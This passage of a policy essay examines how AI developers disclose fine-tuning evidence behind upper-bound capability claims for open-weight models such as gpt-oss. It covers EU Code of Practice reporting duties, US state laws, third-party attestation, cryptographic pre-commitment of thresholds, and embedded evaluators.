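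The first part of this reply is strongest when the fine-tuning worked. A developer making an upper-bound claim, however, is saying that its attack fell short. If it still thinks the details are too dangerous to publish, it presumably believes that somebody could build on them and do considerably better, in which case the margin *b* is large and the claim itself is in doubt. The worry about discouraging experiments is harder to answer, and it is a good reason to let companies show some details privately.

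### Competitors and deadlines

Trade secrecy is a better reason for withholding the training settings than for withholding totals such as chip-hours. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss with its in-house training software, so a full list of settings might show competitors how it builds its products. The number of chip-hours used in one side experiment would reveal much less.

McCaslin and colleagues changed or removed criteria that people familiar with companies' testing flagged as sensitive, but they still ask for a description of the fine-tuning data. They evidently thought a company could describe the data without revealing much.

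Companies also usually produce system cards on "aggressive commercial schedules", with several teams running and reviewing tests at once, according to McCaslin and colleagues. This time pressure can account for a missing explanation or a badly labelled graph. It is a weaker excuse for omitting the compute or the number of steps, since training software normally records both and a developer can report them in a sentence. Wallace and colleagues also had a later chance to add these figures, in the ICLR version of their paper.

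CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), written by an intern at the Washington think tank, recommends that developers disclose enough for auditing without enabling misuse or intellectual property theft. The recommendation leaves open which details an auditor needs and whether the public should see them too.

### What the European Union requires

The European Union's AI Act places extra, binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as having "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which the Commission calls a voluntary tool, sets out a way to meet these duties.

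Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of underestimating a model's capabilities. They must at least match the elicitation abilities of the "misuse actors" relevant to each scenario. The appendix lists fine-tuning as an example of a suitable technique, so a signatory could argue that it had met the standard by other means. That would be hard to argue for an open-weight model, since any serious attacker could fine-tune it.

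The Code doesn't say how much money those misuse actors have, but its security chapter describes one kind of thief as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals, with several months and up to €1 million. That budget is at about the bottom of the seven-figure range that Wallace and colleagues assumed for their attacker. For elicitation, each developer chooses which attacker to assume, so two signatories could do very different amounts of fine-tuning and both believe they had complied.

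A signatory must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, by the time it releases the model. (The AI Office may accept an interim version for up to 15 business days.) The Model Report must include:

- how the developer elicited the model's abilities;
- all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with comparisons across versions of the model;
- at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
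- the access and other resources given to the evaluation teams, which under the Code should include adequate computing budgets, staff and time.

A developer that fine-tuned its model for these tests would therefore have to tell the AI Office so, and arguably also how much compute the team had. The Code does not mention the number of training examples, the search over settings or the stopping rule. The AI Office could still ask about these, because signatories must keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years and provide it on request.

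The Code also has a counterpart to *b*. When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that accounts for possible "under-elicitation of model evaluations". The Model Report must explain the margin and the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's reasoning would no longer hold. The Code doesn't specify a size or formula for the margin, but an official can ask the developer how it arrived at the number.

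The AI Office receives the full Model Report unless national security law requires redactions, but the public sees much less. Signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove material that would weaken safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. Under the Code's definition, a developer can demonstrate reproducibility without publication by securely giving the AI Office its evaluation data, code and elicitation techniques.

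Public scores may not reflect everything a developer has disclosed. The Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Code of Practice Safety and Security* marks elicitation as "Not Mentioned" for five developers, but any of them could have given the AI Office a full account that the institute never saw.

### Which models the Code covers

The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these requirements, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the Code. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

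gpt-oss may fall just below that line. An H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic commonly used for training. At that speed, the 2.1 million hours OpenAI reported for the larger model would come to

2.1 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 ≈ 7.6 × 10^24 operations.

The total could be higher if OpenAI had to count other computing, such as that used to generate training data. The Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold. But the developer of a fairly small open-weight model may have no duty to send anyone a Model Report. An open licence alone does not exempt a model. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the Act relaxes some documentation rules for open-source models, but not for those with systemic risk.

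Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign. It must still obey the Act if its models count as having systemic risk, but it can choose another way to show that it complies.

### The Commission's first requests for information

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information later that month. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests but did not name the companies. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Mätzler, dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them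 to 29 August.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests from the Commission. One covered safety, security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. In October, Arab48 wrote that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about safety and security. If Mondaq is right, that number refers to the copyright requests, and nobody outside the Commission knows how many developers had to answer questions about safety.

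Mondaq's list of topics does not include elicitation or fine-tuning. A company could still provide such evidence in response to the questions about outside evaluations, for example by supplying a reviewer's account of its fine-tuning. Arab48 points out that a request is not a finding of wrongdoing, and neither the questions nor the answers are public.

If the replies are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise, reports that the Commission is building secure test environments for the most advanced models and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. The Commission declined to give details, so it is unclear whether its staff can fine-tune the models there. If they can, they could measure what an independent fine-tuning run achieves, which is more useful for checking an upper-bound claim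 than reading the developer's account of its own run.

This would take skilled people. In 2025 the chairs of the Code urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and warned that its employees constantly faced urgent deadlines. The chairs expected the AI Office to receive "unique information" about companies' risk management. The Act's confidentiality rules require the AI Office to protect companies' trade secrets, so an independent researcher might never learn that an official had judged a fine-tuning run too weak.

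### State laws and federal guidance in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law mentions fine-tuning in its rule for counting a model's training compute, but not in its list of what developers must report. Developers may redact trade secrets and material that could harm public safety, but they must describe the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years.

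A California developer's summary could therefore comply with the law without mentioning fine-tuning. The law also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, over ten times the estimate above for gpt-oss.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the state legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them, but did not require them to publish that record. The governor signed the bill after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, which has no such record-keeping requirement.

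Illinois' SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028. Auditors could see fine-tuning evidence that the public does not, but the value of an audit would depend on what they check. If they only check whether a company followed its own policy, and that policy makes no promise about fine-tuning, the company cannot fail the audit over its fine-tuning.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes guidance on managing the misuse risk of such models. The guidance is voluntary, so it doesn't oblige developers to report fine-tuning to the government or the public. CSIS describes the guidance as taking a marginal-risk approach, the same kind of comparison OpenAI made between gpt-oss and existing open models.

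### Showing the evidence to an independent party

Attestation is the arrangement designed most directly for withheld details. Under STREAM, a developer may leave sensitive information out of its system card without losing marks if it confirms that it gave the information to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party provides a statement about it. McCaslin and colleagues say that a developer should include an outside attestation of the rigour of its elicitation if it could show that rigour only by revealing sensitive details.

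For an upper-bound claim, a useful attestation might read: "We saw the logs of all nine training runs. The developer reported the best one. Its score rose by less than a point over the second half of training. We think an attacker with $1 million would be unlikely to gain more than five points." Readers would get an informed estimate of *b* without seeing any training examples or settings. A statement that the attestor "reviewed the methodology and found it reasonable" would give them almost nothing to use.

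METR's review of gpt-oss is the closest real example of an outside check on fine-tuning evidence. METR vouched for how OpenAI had responded to its advice, but not for how close the fine-tuning run had come to the model's maximum capability.

An attestor can also be too dependent on the developer, which may choose the attestor, decide what to show it and control its future access. The Code offers some protection against this kind of control in independent testing. After release, signatories must give a number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is no riskier than one already judged safe. Signatories normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These rules don't cover inspection of the developer's training records, but a similar limit there would make attestations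 more credible.

Government institutes could review the unpublished details, and may have access to classified expertise that private reviewers lack. They could also fine-tune an open-weight model themselves without permission. None of OpenAI's three named reviewers of the gpt-oss method was a government body.

### Committing to a threshold in advance

A developer can keep a threshold secret and later prove that it chose the threshold before seeing the score. It writes the threshold in a file and runs the file through a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and nobody can feasibly work out the text from the code or find a different text that gives the same code. The developer publishes the code before training starts. When it later releases the file, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the codes match.

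The file needs a long random string as well as the threshold. Without it, an outsider could find the threshold almost instantly by having a computer try all 1,001 possible values between 0 and 100 per cent in steps of 0.1.

The same file could contain the compute budget, the number of planned runs and the stopping rule, which would prevent the developer from quietly changing them after a disappointing or alarming result. The developer could still publish codes for several thresholds and later reveal only the convenient one, so it would need to publish a single code for each model and test. It could also refuse to open the file. Even if it did open the file, the code would prove only that the threshold existed on a certain date, and the threshold might not be sensible.

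A trusted third party can do the same job without cryptography. In an example McCaslin and colleagues wrote for their standard, a developer registers with an outside body that a score below 60 per cent would be strong evidence that its model lacks a particular skill. Reuel and colleagues registered the plan for their own literature review in advance, and they suggest that evaluators use registration systems to record their commitments.

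Neither method is known to have been used on the fine-tuning evidence for gpt-oss, and outsiders cannot check OpenAI's internal record of its thresholds. The EU Code allows a partial check. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers in a framework, confirm the framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The office can then see what the tiers were before release, but not necessarily what they were before the developer saw the test results.

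### Evaluators inside the company, and audits afterwards

An embedded evaluator works inside the company during training, which would help with the problems that a later reviewer finds hardest to detect. The evaluator could see abandoned runs, ask why the developer chose certain data, and object to stopping while the score was still rising. The reviewers of gpt-oss gave their advice before the main experiments, so they could do little of this.

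Under the Code, evaluation teams, including outside ones, should get adequate computing budgets, relevant training data, the model versions with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, access to gradients, which fine-tuning uses to adjust a model's weights. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. An outside team with all of this could do its own fine-tuning run and compare its score with the developer's. A signatory that searches early and finds no qualified outside evaluators can go without them, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

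After the work is finished, an auditor could compare the published account with the training logs, confirm the number of runs and check that the developer reported the best one. That would catch a false or selective account, but the auditor could not extend a run that had stopped too soon. No published account of the gpt-oss fine-tuning describes an embedded evaluator or an audit of the logs.
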